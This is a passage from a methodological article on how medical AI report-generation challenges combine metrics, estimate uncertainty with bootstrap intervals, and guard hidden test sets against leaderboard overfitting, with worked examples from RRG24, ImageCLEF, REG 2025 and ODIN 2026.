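The rule change also decided first place. UMUTeam won in 2025 with 0.343, ahead of DS4DH with 0.336. DS4DH had the best BERTScore, 0.607 to UMUTeam's 0.598, so it would have won under the previous two years' rule. DS4DH also had the best AlignScore, while UMUTeam led on the other four metrics. Teams might have submitted different runs, though, if they had known BERTScore would decide the contest.

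ImageCLEF's 2026 results for 13 teams show how much each metric can change the total. For each metric, the table gives the gap between the lowest and highest scores, multiplied by the metric's weight.

| Metric | Weight | Lowest | Highest | Largest effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-caption similarity | 1/8 | 0.651 | 1.010 | 0.045 |
| UMLS concept F1 | 1/4 | 0.087 | 0.216 | 0.032 |
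| AlignScore | 1/4 | 0.049 | 0.167 | 0.030 |
| ROUGE-1 | 1/8 | 0.182 | 0.323 | 0.018 |
| BERTScore | 1/8 | 0.540 | 0.625 | 0.011 |
| BLEURT | 1/8 | 0.295 | 0.356 | 0.008 |

Image-caption similarity has half the weight of AlignScore but one and a half times its effect. It accounts for 37% of the gap between the winner, AIstatLab (0.376), and the last team (0.253). AIstatLab ranked only ninth of 13 on AlignScore, but its first-place scores on the other five metrics easily made up for this.

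Similarity is also the metric that does not use the reference caption, and a general-purpose model can score very well on it. In 2025 the organisers ran Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, without training it on their data. It scored higher on similarity than any of the eight teams. Six teams beat it on BERTScore and seven on AlignScore, yet its overall score of 0.310 would have placed it fifth.

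The similarity scores may have a large range partly because of how they are scaled. The similarity between two embeddings cannot normally exceed 1, so a score of 1.010 means that the organisers scale it up. They based their metric on CLIPScore, which multiplies the similarity by 2.5. If they use the same factor, removing it would swap second and third place in 2026 even though the captions had not changed, with dsgt_caption moving ahead of UFPE-Essex-UNED by less than 0.001.

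One remedy is to put the metrics on a common scale before averaging, for example by giving the worst team 0 and the best team 1 on each. In the Findings table of RRG24, this leaves e-Health CSIRO ahead of MAIRA, by 0.98 to 0.93, but lifts iHealth-Chile-1 above iHealth-Chile-3&2, by 0.24 to 0.10. However, a team's score then depends on who else took part. One very weak team stretches the scale and shrinks the differences among the others. Organisers can avoid this by choosing the end points of the scale in advance. UNICORN's *Challenge results*, from a contest with 20 tasks in radiology, pathology and language, also normalises the scores before averaging, since the tasks do not share one metric.

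### The weighted mean

Organisers who trust some metrics more than others can say so in the formula. For REG 2025, the contest on pathology reports, Lee and colleagues used

ranking score = 0.15 × (ROUGE-L + BLEU-4) + 0.40 × KEY + 0.30 × EMB

KEY is the number of clinically relevant keywords that both reports contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If each report has four keywords and they share three, KEY is 3/5, or 0.6. EMB measures how similar the two reports' embeddings from a biomedical language model are. The organisers added it because keywords alone may miss a negation, such as a statement that a specimen doesn't include muscle.

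In REG 2025, the stated weights are a poor guide to each metric's influence. On the second test set, IMAGINE Lab scored 0.849, while MI-Gen, an existing public model that the organisers scored for comparison, got 0.706. KEY has a weight of 40% but accounted for 52% of that gap. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, which compare wording, have a combined weight of 30% and accounted for 41%. EMB, which the organisers included to capture meaning, also has a weight of 30% but accounted for only 7%, because the two systems scored 0.977 and 0.945 on it. Most good systems get an EMB score close to 1, so the metric barely separates them.

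The formula did separate serious errors from lesser ones in a prostate biopsy that Lee and colleagues examined, in which cancer filled 5% of the tissue. Systems that gave the correct diagnosis and grade scored about 0.975. Those that found the cancer but graded it wrongly scored about 0.73, and those that reported no tumour scored between 0.39 and 0.41. Errors in estimating the cancer's volume had almost no effect. Three systems estimated it at 15%, 50% and 90%, and their scores differed by no more than 0.0002.

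It is less clear how well the formula matches expert opinion in general. Lee and colleagues say that its ranking came closest to pathologists' assessments in a smaller pilot contest in 2024, but they give no correlation. One example and one unquantified comparison are weak evidence for the exact weights.

REG 2025 had a second set of weights. Teams reported on 1,000 slides from the four Asian hospitals that had supplied the training data, and later on another 1,000, half of them from a German hospital. The final score was 20% of the first result plus 80% of the second. IMAGINE Lab had the best score in the second phase, but finished third overall:

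| Team | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICGI | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| ICL_PathReport | 0.735 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| IMAGINE Lab | 0.626 | 0.849 | 0.805 |

IMAGINE Lab trailed ICGI by 0.184 in the first phase and led by only 0.002 in the second, so it would have won only if the first phase had counted for less than about 1.2%. Part of the deficit looks like a technical error, because IMAGINE Lab's BLEU-4 rose from 0.09 in the first phase to 0.69 in the second, while its ROUGE-L changed much less. ICGI's win is therefore fair under almost any weighting of the phases, though IMAGINE Lab's poor first-phase result contributed to it.

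The rule for missing results can matter as much as the weights. NW-TIA skipped the first phase and had the fourth-best score in the second, 0.828. Since a skipped phase counted as zero, its final score was 0.8 × 0.828, or 0.663, and it came 11th. UNICORN likewise gives a team the worst possible score for any task it leaves out. Such harsh rules discourage teams from entering only the tests that suit them, but a low rank may then result from a skipped test.

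### The mean of ranks

Instead of averaging scores, organisers can rank the teams on each metric and average the ranks. A rank is the same whether a metric runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, so units no longer matter, but using ranks discards the size of each lead. Under this method, MAIRA would have won the Findings table of RRG24 with a mean rank of 1.4 against 1.6, because a lead of 0.4 points on BERTScore counts for as much as one of 3.2 points on F1-RadGraph. iHealth-Chile-1 would have moved up from last place to seventh.

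The more surprising flaw is that two teams can change places because of teams that finish behind both of them. Suppose that four systems compete on three metrics:

| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

When a challenge orders systems by their mean rank across metrics, which of two systems comes out ahead can depend on whether weaker ones take part. In a challenge with four systems and three metrics, system A might rank 1, 1 and 4, for a mean of 2, and system B might rank 2, 2 and 1, for a mean of 1.67, so B wins. If the other two systems, C and D, withdraw and no scores change, A moves up from fourth to second on the third metric. Its mean rank becomes 1.33 while B's stays at 1.67, so A wins.

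ToothFairy3, a 2025 contest in outlining teeth and jaw structures on three-dimensional scans, came close to a real case. The organisers ranked systems on Dice (how much the outlined volume overlaps the reference), on HD95 (how far apart the two outlines are), and on running time. ToothFairy3's *Challenge Winners* (2025) lists these results for the top three:

| Team | Seconds | Dice rank | HD95 rank | Final |
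|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIR-Lab | 40.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| sjtu_eiee_2-426lab | 17.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Black_Myth | 90.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

The final figures match a plain average of the two accuracy ranks and each team's place on running time. Black_Myth was the most accurate team on both measures but came third because it was seventh on speed. DLaBella29 and medlab, which both finished outside the top three, had times of 74 and 80 seconds, between TAIR-Lab's and Black_Myth's. Without them, Black_Myth would have been fifth on speed, and its average would have dropped to about 3.1, level with the winner's. The accuracy ranks would also have shifted a little, so we can't tell from the table who would have won.

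No way of combining ranks fully solves this. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies to metrics. Suppose a rule ranks three or more systems using only their order on each metric, and always produces a complete ranking. Suppose also that it puts A above B whenever every metric does, and that the order of A and B never depends on other systems. Then a single metric must decide every comparison, as happens when a challenge ranks by one primary metric. Averaging the scores avoids the theorem because it uses the size of the differences, but the ranking then depends on each metric's units.

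### Automatic ranking, then clinicians

ODIN 2026, the dental contest, used the metrics to choose finalists and surgeons to rank them. According to the rules of ODIN 2026, the automatic score is

score = 0.8 × RadFact F1 + 0.2 × (BLEU-4 + METEOR) ÷ 2

RadFact F1 combines RadFact's logical precision and logical recall. METEOR, a wording metric, matches single words, weights recall about nine times as heavily as precision, and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered through the text. The organisers kept the wording metrics because these favour readable, conventional reports and can separate systems of similar clinical accuracy.

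The live leaderboard could not run RadFact, so during the contest it ranked teams by the 20% of the overall score that measures wording. George, Arun and colleagues (2026), who competed, report in *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* that they wrote their own program to approximate RadFact and tested several versions of their system on the 622 public cases. The version tuned for the wording metrics had the best BLEU-4 (0.166) but the lowest estimated overall score (0.291). The version tuned for the whole formula had a BLEU-4 of 0.127 and an estimated overall score of 0.412. The overall scores rely on a substitute for RadFact, but the direction of the difference is plausible, since a report can match more phrases by making many claims that are false for the patient.

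*EviDent-CBCT* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for the task of describing three-dimensional X-ray scans of the jaw. The team's final entry came third on the live board and first on METEOR, but it is not among the top three in those results. The hidden test set had 50 scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

| System | RadFact F1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Automatic score | Surgeons' rating |
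|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shivam.singh | 0.392 | 0.148 | 0.327 | 0.361 | 1307 |
| EviDent-CBCT | 0.325 | 0.121 | 0.317 | 0.303 | 985 |
| ViktorB | 0.232 | 0.087 | 0.283 | 0.223 | 1172 |

The published scores fit the formula. RadFact accounts for over 90% of the gap between any two of the three systems, a larger share than its weight suggests.

For the second phase, the organisers could select up to seven systems by their automatic scores. A maxillofacial surgeon saw the case with two anonymous reports side by side and chose one of them or declared a tie. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with a version of the Elo system, which comes from chess. Before each comparison, the ratings imply a chance that system A will win:

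chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A system gains points when it does better than expected and loses points when it does worse, so beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale of 400, the ratings in the table mean that surgeons would prefer shivam.singh to EviDent-CBCT about 86% of the time, and ViktorB to EviDent-CBCT about 75% of the time.

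The surgeons agreed with the metrics on first place but ranked ViktorB above EviDent-CBCT. ViktorB scored lower on RadFact, BLEU-4 and METEOR, so a plain mean, any weighted mean and a mean of ranks would all have put EviDent-CBCT ahead.

One likely cause is that the surgeons had the case in front of them, while all three metrics compare a generated report with a written one. Hao and colleagues note that routine dental reports do not list everything visible on the scan, so a correct extra finding can lower a system's RadFact score and still please a surgeon. Surgeons may also have preferred ViktorB's writing style, which would be weaker evidence of its accuracy.

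Clinicians' judgements vary too. *Occlusal Geometry in Closed Form for Orthodontic Report Generation* (2026), which is about the contest's other task, notes that two clinicians describing the same patient agree on fewer than half of their findings. A different panel of surgeons might have rated the finalists differently, and with 50 cases, chance could also have affected the result.

Automatic metrics select the finalists, so clinicians can correct the order of only those systems. If surgeons can prefer a system whose automatic score is a quarter lower, they might also have preferred one they never saw because the metrics ranked it eighth.

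The result was more reassuring in "Discharge Me!", a sister task of RRG24 in which 16 teams generated two sections of a patient's hospital discharge summary. Xu and colleagues ranked the teams by the plain mean of eight metrics, then asked six clinicians to rate the top six teams from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, readability and overall preference. The ratings, from three clinicians per team, put the six teams in exactly the same order as the metrics, which would happen by chance once in 720 tries.

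The two rankings matched despite some disagreement in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians put the team aehrc last of the six on the summary of the hospital stay and first on the instructions for the patient, and the average of all the ratings placed it third. Pairs of clinicians also agreed rather poorly with each other. The automatic scores from second to sixth place ranged only from 0.300 to 0.284, so a small change in the metrics could have broken the match. The winner, WisPerMed, led clearly by both methods. In both contests, the clinicians also ranked first the team that led by a wide margin on the metrics, but two contests are too few to tell how often this happens.

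### One number or all of them

A contest needs a ranking, if only to award prizes, and declaring one formula prevents anyone from picking a favourable metric after seeing the results. Without one, MAIRA and e-Health CSIRO could both have claimed victory in RRG24, each citing real scores. Showing only the combined score can also make it harder for teams to tune their systems to individual metrics, which is why Lee and colleagues did so on the REG 2025 leaderboard.

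A ranking formula helps only if the organisers state it clearly. One paragraph of ImageCLEF's 2026 rules names BERTScore as the primary metric, while another says that the average of six metrics decides the ranking. AIstatLab came first on both measures, but UFPE-Essex-UNED, which came second on the average, would have come fifth on BERTScore.

The argument for publishing every score is that readers have different needs. A hospital whose radiologists already check each draft may worry most about omissions, and it can't use a table of averages to find a suitable system. Separate scores also expose a faulty metric, as they did in 2024 when ClinicalBLEURT ranked the systems in an odd order. Clinicians ranked aehrc very differently on the two sections in "Discharge Me!", but the leaderboard gives each metric only as an average over both, so readers can't check whether the metrics did the same.

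The two aims conflict only while a contest is running. Organisers can show one number until the deadline and release all the components afterwards, as Lee and colleagues did. Readers can then test whether a win survives a change of rule. This table does so for four rankings:

| Ranking | Official rule | Mean of ranks | BERTScore alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRG24, Findings | e-Health CSIRO | MAIRA | MAIRA |
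| RRG24, Impression | e-Health CSIRO | e-Health CSIRO | MAIRA |
| ImageCLEF 2025 | UMUTeam | UMUTeam | DS4DH |
| ImageCLEF 2026 | AIstatLab | AIstatLab | AIstatLab |

BERTScore alone measures medical accuracy poorly, so the last column matters less than the one before it. AIstatLab is the only team that wins under all three rules. It would still win without image-caption similarity, the metric that changed the total most, but UFPE-Essex-UNED would then drop from second to fourth.

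## How much of a ranking is chance

A contest's ranking can depend on which patients happened to be in the test set, even if the metrics and formula were fixed in advance. RRG24 ranked its teams on 1,063 hidden cases with a Findings section, a tiny sample of the X-rays such systems might report on. Another 1,063 cases from the same source would have given every team a slightly different score, and teams with close scores might have changed places. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, and it would affect even a metric that agreed perfectly with radiologists.

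### The standard error of a gap

Sampling error averages out just as a metric's random mistakes do. If the difference between two systems' scores varies from case to case with a standard deviation of s, the average difference over n cases has a standard error of s ÷ √n. This is how far the measured average typically falls from the average over unlimited similar cases.

In RRG24, e-Health CSIRO beat MAIRA by 0.48 points on 1,063 test cases. The published tables contain only team averages, so s, the standard deviation of the per-case differences between the two systems, has to be assumed. If s is 15 points and the overall score is a plain average over cases, the standard error of the gap is 15 ÷ √1,063, or 0.46 points, and the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.42 to 1.38. The result would then be compatible with a small true lead for MAIRA, and the chance that MAIRA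 is at least as good would be about 15%. The test set would need about 3,750 cases for the interval around a 0.48-point gap to exclude zero. If s were only 5 points, the standard error would be 0.15 and the win would be convincing.

The value of s depends on how alike the two systems are:

s² = s(A)² + s(B)² − 2 × r × s(A) × s(B)

Here s(A) and s(B) are the standard deviations of each system's scores, and r is the correlation between those scores. Two systems that score poorly on the same patients have a high r, so the difference between their scores varies less from patient to patient. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reports a median correlation of 0.67 between models that outline organs and tumours. If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard deviation of the difference, s, is about 16 with that correlation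 and 28 with none. Readers who check only whether the two systems' confidence intervals overlap ignore this correlation and can miss a real difference.

Corbière and colleagues calculated intervals on real reports that show the effect of sample size (n). The table shows how many clinically significant errors per report MAIRA-2 avoided compared with their all-normal template.

| Test set | Examinations | Errors avoided per report | 95% interval |
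|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 2,347 | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| IU X-ray | 590 | 0.012 | −0.031 to 0.053 |
| CheXpert Plus | 62 | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.11 |

CheXpert Plus has about 1/38 as many cases as MIMIC-CXR, and its interval is about six times as wide, as expected if width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. On IU X-ray, the interval includes zero, so chance could explain MAIRA-2's lead over the template.

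The same reasoning applies to the ReXrank challenge. If the severity ratings of two systems' reports on the same patient differ with a standard deviation of one grade, the standard error of their average difference on the 10,000 private cases is 0.01 of a grade. MedVersa leads Libra, in third place, by about 0.009, which is too little to separate them, but its lead of 0.03 over MoERad-IU is probably real. On the 62 cases of CheXpert Plus, the standard error is 0.13, and the range from second place to 18th is only 0.16.

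### The bootstrap

The formula works for scores that are averages over cases. F1-CheXbert isn't one, because the script pools the labels of the whole test set before it computes F1, and no single report has a score that could go into a standard deviation. The bootstrap avoids the problem by imitating new test sets:

1. From the n test cases, draw n at random, returning each case before the next draw. Some cases come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
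2. Using the same drawn cases for every system, recompute each metric by its own averaging rule, then the overall score and the ranking.
3. Repeat this many times, commonly 1,000 to 10,000.
4. Sort the gaps between two systems from all the draws and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval. The share of draws in which a team comes first shows how stable its win is.

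*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), which introduces a report-writing system, uses this procedure with 10,000 draws and recomputes the pooled scores for each draw.

Recomputing the score matters when a finding is rare, because one patient can then change it by far more than the gaps between leading teams. In the earlier example of macro averaging, a system with an F1 of 0.80 on effusions found only one of five fractures, for a macro average of 0.50. In the 37% of draws that leave out the patient whose fracture it found, the F1 for fractures is zero and the macro average drops to 0.40. In draws that include this patient twice, the macro average rises to 0.57 if nothing else changes.

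André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, checked how often such intervals contain the true value. They simulated test sets of different sizes for 19 models on each of 24 image classification and outlining tasks. The percentile bootstrap described above was the most dependable method overall. Macro averages needed more cases than micro averages. An interval for accuracy contained the true value about 94% of the time with roughly 50 cases, but one for balanced accuracy, the macro version, needed three times as many to reach the same rate. The study didn't include report metrics, but F1-CheXbert probably behaves similarly because it is a classification score. André and colleagues also note that a bootstrap interval usually takes seconds to compute, so computing time is no reason to leave it out.

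If some patients have several examinations, each draw should select patients rather than examinations, since two X-rays of one person are not independent. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes this approach. Drawing patients may make little difference to the result. When Schwartz and colleagues did so instead of drawing examinations, in a set of 498 examinations from 361 patients, their intervals became 0.91 to 1.14 times as wide.

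The choice of hospitals also affects a ranking, and this is harder to account for. Zhang and colleagues ranked the 24 ReXrank systems separately at 30 of the sites that supplied the private test set. MedVersa came first at several sites but 17th, 19th and 20th at three others. Some of this variation is sampling error, because a single site has few cases, and some probably reflects real differences in patients, equipment and reporting style. Drawing patients at random from the pooled set doesn't show how the systems would rank at hospitals outside it. Organisers with many sites could draw whole hospitals instead, which would usually give wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

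### The 2018 study of challenge rankings

Much of the concern about unstable rankings goes back to *Is the winner really the best?* by Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018). They catalogued 150 biomedical imaging challenges held up to 2016, with 549 tasks. The median task had only 20 test cases, and organisers had published their choice of statistical tests for just 6% of tasks.

The researchers obtained case-by-case results for 56 tasks from the organisers of segmentation contests held in 2015, in which systems outline a structure on a scan. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples per task and ranked the teams by each of three metrics: Dice, the Hausdorff distance (the largest gap between the two outlines) and HD95, which leaves out the largest 5% of gaps. For the few tasks in which several people had drawn the reference outlines, they also compared the rankings produced by each person's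 outlines.

| Ranking metric | Tasks in which the winner always stayed first | Pairs of annotators whose outlines gave different rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 21% | 15% |
| Hausdorff distance | 11% | 46% |
| HD95 | 9% | 62% |

The last column rests on 13 comparisons, ten of them from one task with five annotators, so its percentages are rough.

Removing one test case could also change the winner, as could changing the metric. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could each have come first if a single case had been removed. In another, the team ranked tenth and last by the Hausdorff distance ranked first by HD95. Rankings were more stable when organisers used the mean of each team's scores rather than the median, and when they averaged scores over cases before ranking the teams rather than ranking the teams on every case.

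These results don't transfer directly to report writing, where test sets are now far larger. Averaging scores over 1,000 reports removes much of the noise that remains with 20 scans. But the leading teams may be closer together, and a larger test set makes the ranking more reliable only if the gaps between teams shrink less than the standard error does.

### Claims that a new model is better

Papers that introduce new models have the same weakness. Christodoulou and colleagues examined 347 papers on classification and segmentation from the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. The median lead over the next best method was 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

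For the 174 papers that gave enough information, one study estimated the probability that the second-best method was actually as good as the first or better, given the published results. This probability cannot exceed 50%, because the first method did score higher. It was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. By the same reasoning, bringing the probability down to 5% with a lead of 0.01 would take about 4,000 test images in classification and 620 in segmentation. With the assumed standard deviation of 15 points, the probability for e-Health CSIRO's win in RRG24 would also be above 5%.

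The estimates are less certain because few papers publish how strongly two models' results correlate. Christodoulou and colleagues used typical values from other datasets instead, and they also estimated many of the standard deviations. The conclusions held when they tried lower and higher values. An earlier paper from the same group, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), found that the confidence interval was usually wider than the improvement a paper announced.

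### What recent contests publish

Some contests with fixed answers now publish how stable their rankings are, and that stability varies widely. *TriALS* (2026) reports that in the TriALS contest, on outlining liver lesions in CT scans, the team mic came first in every bootstrap draw on scans with contrast dye, at every hospital and on every metric. The winner was much less certain in RARE25, a contest on detecting early cancer in the esophagus. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports that the team ISMY came first in 60.0% of draws and the runner-up, UT, in 30.0% on the official metric, which is the share of alarms that are correct when a system catches 90% of cancers. When systems were ranked by the area under the precision-recall curve, UT came first in 58.0% of draws and ISMY in fewer than 1%.

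*Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) reports a common pattern in the MARIO challenge on eye scans. On the first task, the top two teams were clearly separate, but the intervals for places three to nine overlapped substantially. On the second task, predicting how the disease would progress, no two teams differed significantly, and the best score came almost entirely from patients whose disease stayed stable.

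Munk, Cerri and colleagues (2026) analysed FOMO25, a brain MRI contest, in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*. They used 10,000 bootstrap draws and paired permutation tests, and grouped teams that did not differ significantly into performance tiers. A permutation test randomly swaps two systems' results case by case and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Two teams share sixth place in FOMO25's official table because both had a mean rank of 5.5, not because of these tests.

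The main report-writing contests are behind in reporting uncertainty. Xu and colleagues gave the RRG24 scores to two decimal places, Zhang and colleagues gave ReXrank's to three, and Lee and colleagues gave REG 2025's to four, all without confidence intervals. IMAGINE Lab won the second phase of REG 2025 by 0.0022, according to *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (2026), a participant's paper. With 1,000 slides, that lead would be at least two standard errors only if the difference between the two teams' scores on each slide had a standard deviation of about 0.035 or less. Grading one prostate cancer wrongly lowered a slide's score by about 0.24, so the standard deviation is probably larger, and first and second place in that phase may well have been a statistical tie.

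Only the organisers can fill this gap, because only they hold the hidden reference reports and the case-by-case scores. Liu and colleagues ran significance tests on all the results for UniRG-CXR except those from the ReXrank leaderboard, whose evaluation data are not public. The organisers could use the RadEval package from Xu and colleagues, which includes both bootstrap and permutation tests.

Significance tests can also mislead. A table of 24 systems contains 276 pairs, so if all the systems were equally good, a 5% threshold would still flag about 14 pairs as different. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* uses one-sided tests, which check only whether the new system is better and reach significance more easily. Maier-Hein and colleagues also found contests in which the top two teams differed with high significance but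 the bootstrap ranking was very unstable, and others in which the reverse was true, so testing two teams can't replace resampling the whole table.

### Seeds, missing reports and a second radiologist

Bootstrap intervals describe a finished model. André and colleagues distinguish this from the uncertainty of the training method, which also depends on the training examples, the settings and the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. A hospital choosing a product needs only the first kind of uncertainty, but a researcher who wants to copy the winning method needs both. Suppose that retraining shifts each system's score with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standard error of the gap between e-Health CSIRO's and MAIRA's methods would rise from 0.46 to

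√(0.46² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.63

and no number of extra test cases could bring it below 0.42. Organisers could measure this by asking the leading teams for several trained versions of their system.

Missing results can also change a ranking. If a system crashes on a case, the organisers can score the case as zero, ignore it, or drop it for every team. At the level of scores in RRG24, about 14 blank reports scored as zero would lower a team's score by roughly the winning margin. Ignoring missing results favours systems that produce no output for difficult images. Maier-Hein and colleagues tested this effect by deleting each team's results with a Dice score below 0.5, which a participant could probably have spotted by eye. One in four of the 419 losing entries would then have come first. In their catalogue, 82% of tasks had no published rule for missing results.

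If one system can't process a case, dropping that case for every system is fairer, but it changes the test set. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) compares seven report generators on the 1,755 reports, out of 1,863, that all seven could process. The comparison doesn't measure how they perform on the other 108, which may be unusual.

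The reference reports are the source of variation that report-writing contests measure least. The usual bootstrap keeps them fixed, so its intervals don't include how much the scores would change if another radiologist had written the references. Random differences between two radiologists, such as whether one mentions a minor scar, would largely average out over 1,000 cases, but a consistent difference in style could reorder the teams. Organisers could estimate the effect by having a second radiologist report on a few hundred test cases without seeing the first reports, and ranking the teams against each set of references.

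## Public and hidden test sets

A confidence interval assumes that the test cases played no part in choosing the system. If a team scores ten versions of its software on the test set and enters the best one, part of that version's lead is luck with those patients. Resampling the patients doesn't remove the luck, because every resample is drawn from them. Organisers limit the problem by keeping some test data from participants, but they call quite different arrangements "hidden".

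### What organisers keep back

In RRG24, participants received images and radiologists' reports for the public test set but only images for the hidden one, according to *AIRI at RRG24* (Samokhin, Munkhoeva and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the competing team AIRI. Each team ran its system on its own computers and uploaded the generated text.

This arrangement is simple, but it gives teams the test images. A team could ask a radiologist to correct its reports, or compare the output of several versions of its system and submit the one that reads best on these patients. In REG 2025, the pathology contest, Lee and colleagues handed out 1,000 slides without reports in each phase and gave teams three weeks to send in text. At five minutes a slide, a pathologist could write all 1,000 reports in about 83 hours. There is no sign that anyone did, but the design wouldn't have prevented it.

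Organisers can also withhold the images and run the teams' software themselves. Teams usually send it as a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. *ENSAM* (2025), which introduces a system for outlining structures on three-dimensional scans, describes such a contest, in which the suppliers of the baseline models also sent containers. ReXrank accepts models as submissions, and Zhang and colleagues keep the 10,000 ReXGradient examinations private.

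Grand Challenge's *HEADLINE*, a 2026 contest on reports for head CT, planned to open a "sanity check" phase 11 days before the test phase. This was presumably to let teams find faults early, since software that works in one laboratory often crashes in another. Participants also needed a verified account, which makes it harder for one person to get around a submission limit by registering several times.

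"Hidden" can also describe an external test set, which comes from a hospital that supplied no training data. Organisers may release its images or withhold them. RadSum23, a 2023 contest in which systems read the Findings of a report and wrote the Impression, had an external set of 1,000 chest X-ray cases from Stanford Hospital. According to *Overview of the RadSum23 Shared Task* (Delbrouck, Varma and colleagues, 2023), participants received everything in this set except the radiologists' Impressions.

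| Test set | Cases | Did teams have the input? | Did teams have the reference text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRG24, public | 2,692 Findings, 2,967 Impressions | Yes | Yes |
| RRG24, hidden | 1,063 Findings, 1,428 Impressions | Yes | No |
| RadSum23, Stanford | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| REG 2025, each phase | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| ReXGradient | 10,000 | No | No |

In "Discharge Me!", the sister task of RRG24 on discharge summaries, Xu and colleagues also concealed which cases counted. The script scored a hidden subset of 250 cases from each phase's test data, so a team that wanted to write some answers by hand wouldn't know which ones to work on. But the standard error is about twice as large with 250 cases as with 1,063, so luck affects the scores more.

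### How scores leak information

Withholding the reference reports doesn't help much if teams can get their systems scored as often as they like, because each score reveals a little about the hidden reports. A team that adjusts its system in response to the scores starts to fit it to the test set.

The simplest leak needs no feedback during the contest. Suppose a team submits 30 equally good runs and the organisers list the best one. Chance spreads the 30 scores around their common true level, and the highest is expected to land about two standard errors above it. In general,

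expected best score = true score + m × √(1 − r) × standard error

Here m depends on the number of runs, and r is the correlation between the scores of any two runs. Runs from one team are usually variants of the same system, so r is high and the gain is smaller. The table applies the formula to a test set of 1,063 cases. Each run's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error is 0.61 points.

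| Runs | m | Gain in points, unrelated runs | Gain in points, r = 0.9 | A contest with this limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.11 | REG 2025, in each phase |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.16 | ImageCLEF 2026 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.71 | 0.23 | CXR-LT 2026 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.94 | 0.30 | ImageCLEF before 2025 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.25 | 0.40 | ImageCLEF 2025 |

e-Health CSIRO won the Findings section of RRG24 by 0.48 points, so even closely related runs could produce much of such a lead. If every team used the same number of runs, the gains would largely cancel. The ranking suffers when one team submits 30 runs and its rival two.

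Feedback during the contest makes the leak worse. In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described how to climb a leaderboard without knowing anything about the task. In a contest with yes-or-no answers, a team submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each case. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 test cases and 200 submissions, the vote would be right on about 60% of the test cases but only 50% of new ones.

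The trick also works on reports. A team could generate two equally good drafts for every X-ray, choose between them at random, and use the scores in the same way. After 200 submissions, it would have the higher-scoring draft for about 60% of the X-rays. If the two drafts typically differ by 15 points, that adds 1.5 points to the average, three times the winning margin in RRG24, without any change to the system. Few teams would do this on purpose, but a team that spends weeks changing one setting at a time and keeping each change that raises the score does something similar more slowly.

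Blum and Hardt's remedy was a scoring rule called the Ladder. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise sees the old score. This hides the small rises and falls in score that the attack relies on. Also in 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the "reusable holdout", in which a program compares a system's scores on the training data and the hidden data. If the two are close, the team sees only its training score. Otherwise it sees the hidden score with random noise added.

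Overfitting to the public test data has been a smaller problem in practice than in theory, at least on Kaggle, a website for general machine learning competitions. Kaggle teams see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest, and a separate part decides the final ranking. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One likely reason is that teams submit sensible, closely related models rather than random guesses. The result is only partly reassuring for medical contests, because their test sets are often smaller and some have no separate final set.

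### Submission limits in practice

Organisers of medical contests mostly rely on limiting the number of submissions. In CXR-LT 2026, teams made 2,475 submissions to the development leaderboard, but Dong and colleagues accepted at most five predictions on the test set and showed no scores for them until the contest was over. Hiding the scores prevents teams from tuning their systems step by step on the test set, though luck still plays some part if the best of the five counts.

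ImageCLEF moved in the other direction in 2025. Damm and colleagues raised the limit on graded runs from 10 to 30 per team, to make up for heavier computation and for submissions that failed because of Docker. Their main results table lists each team's best run, chosen by its score on the test set. That sounds like a recipe for a lucky winner, but the numbers of runs suggest otherwise:

| Team | Graded runs in caption prediction |
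|---|---|
| AI Stat Lab | 28 |
| AUEB NLP Group | 26 |
| UIT-Oggy | 23 |
| DS4DH | 11 |
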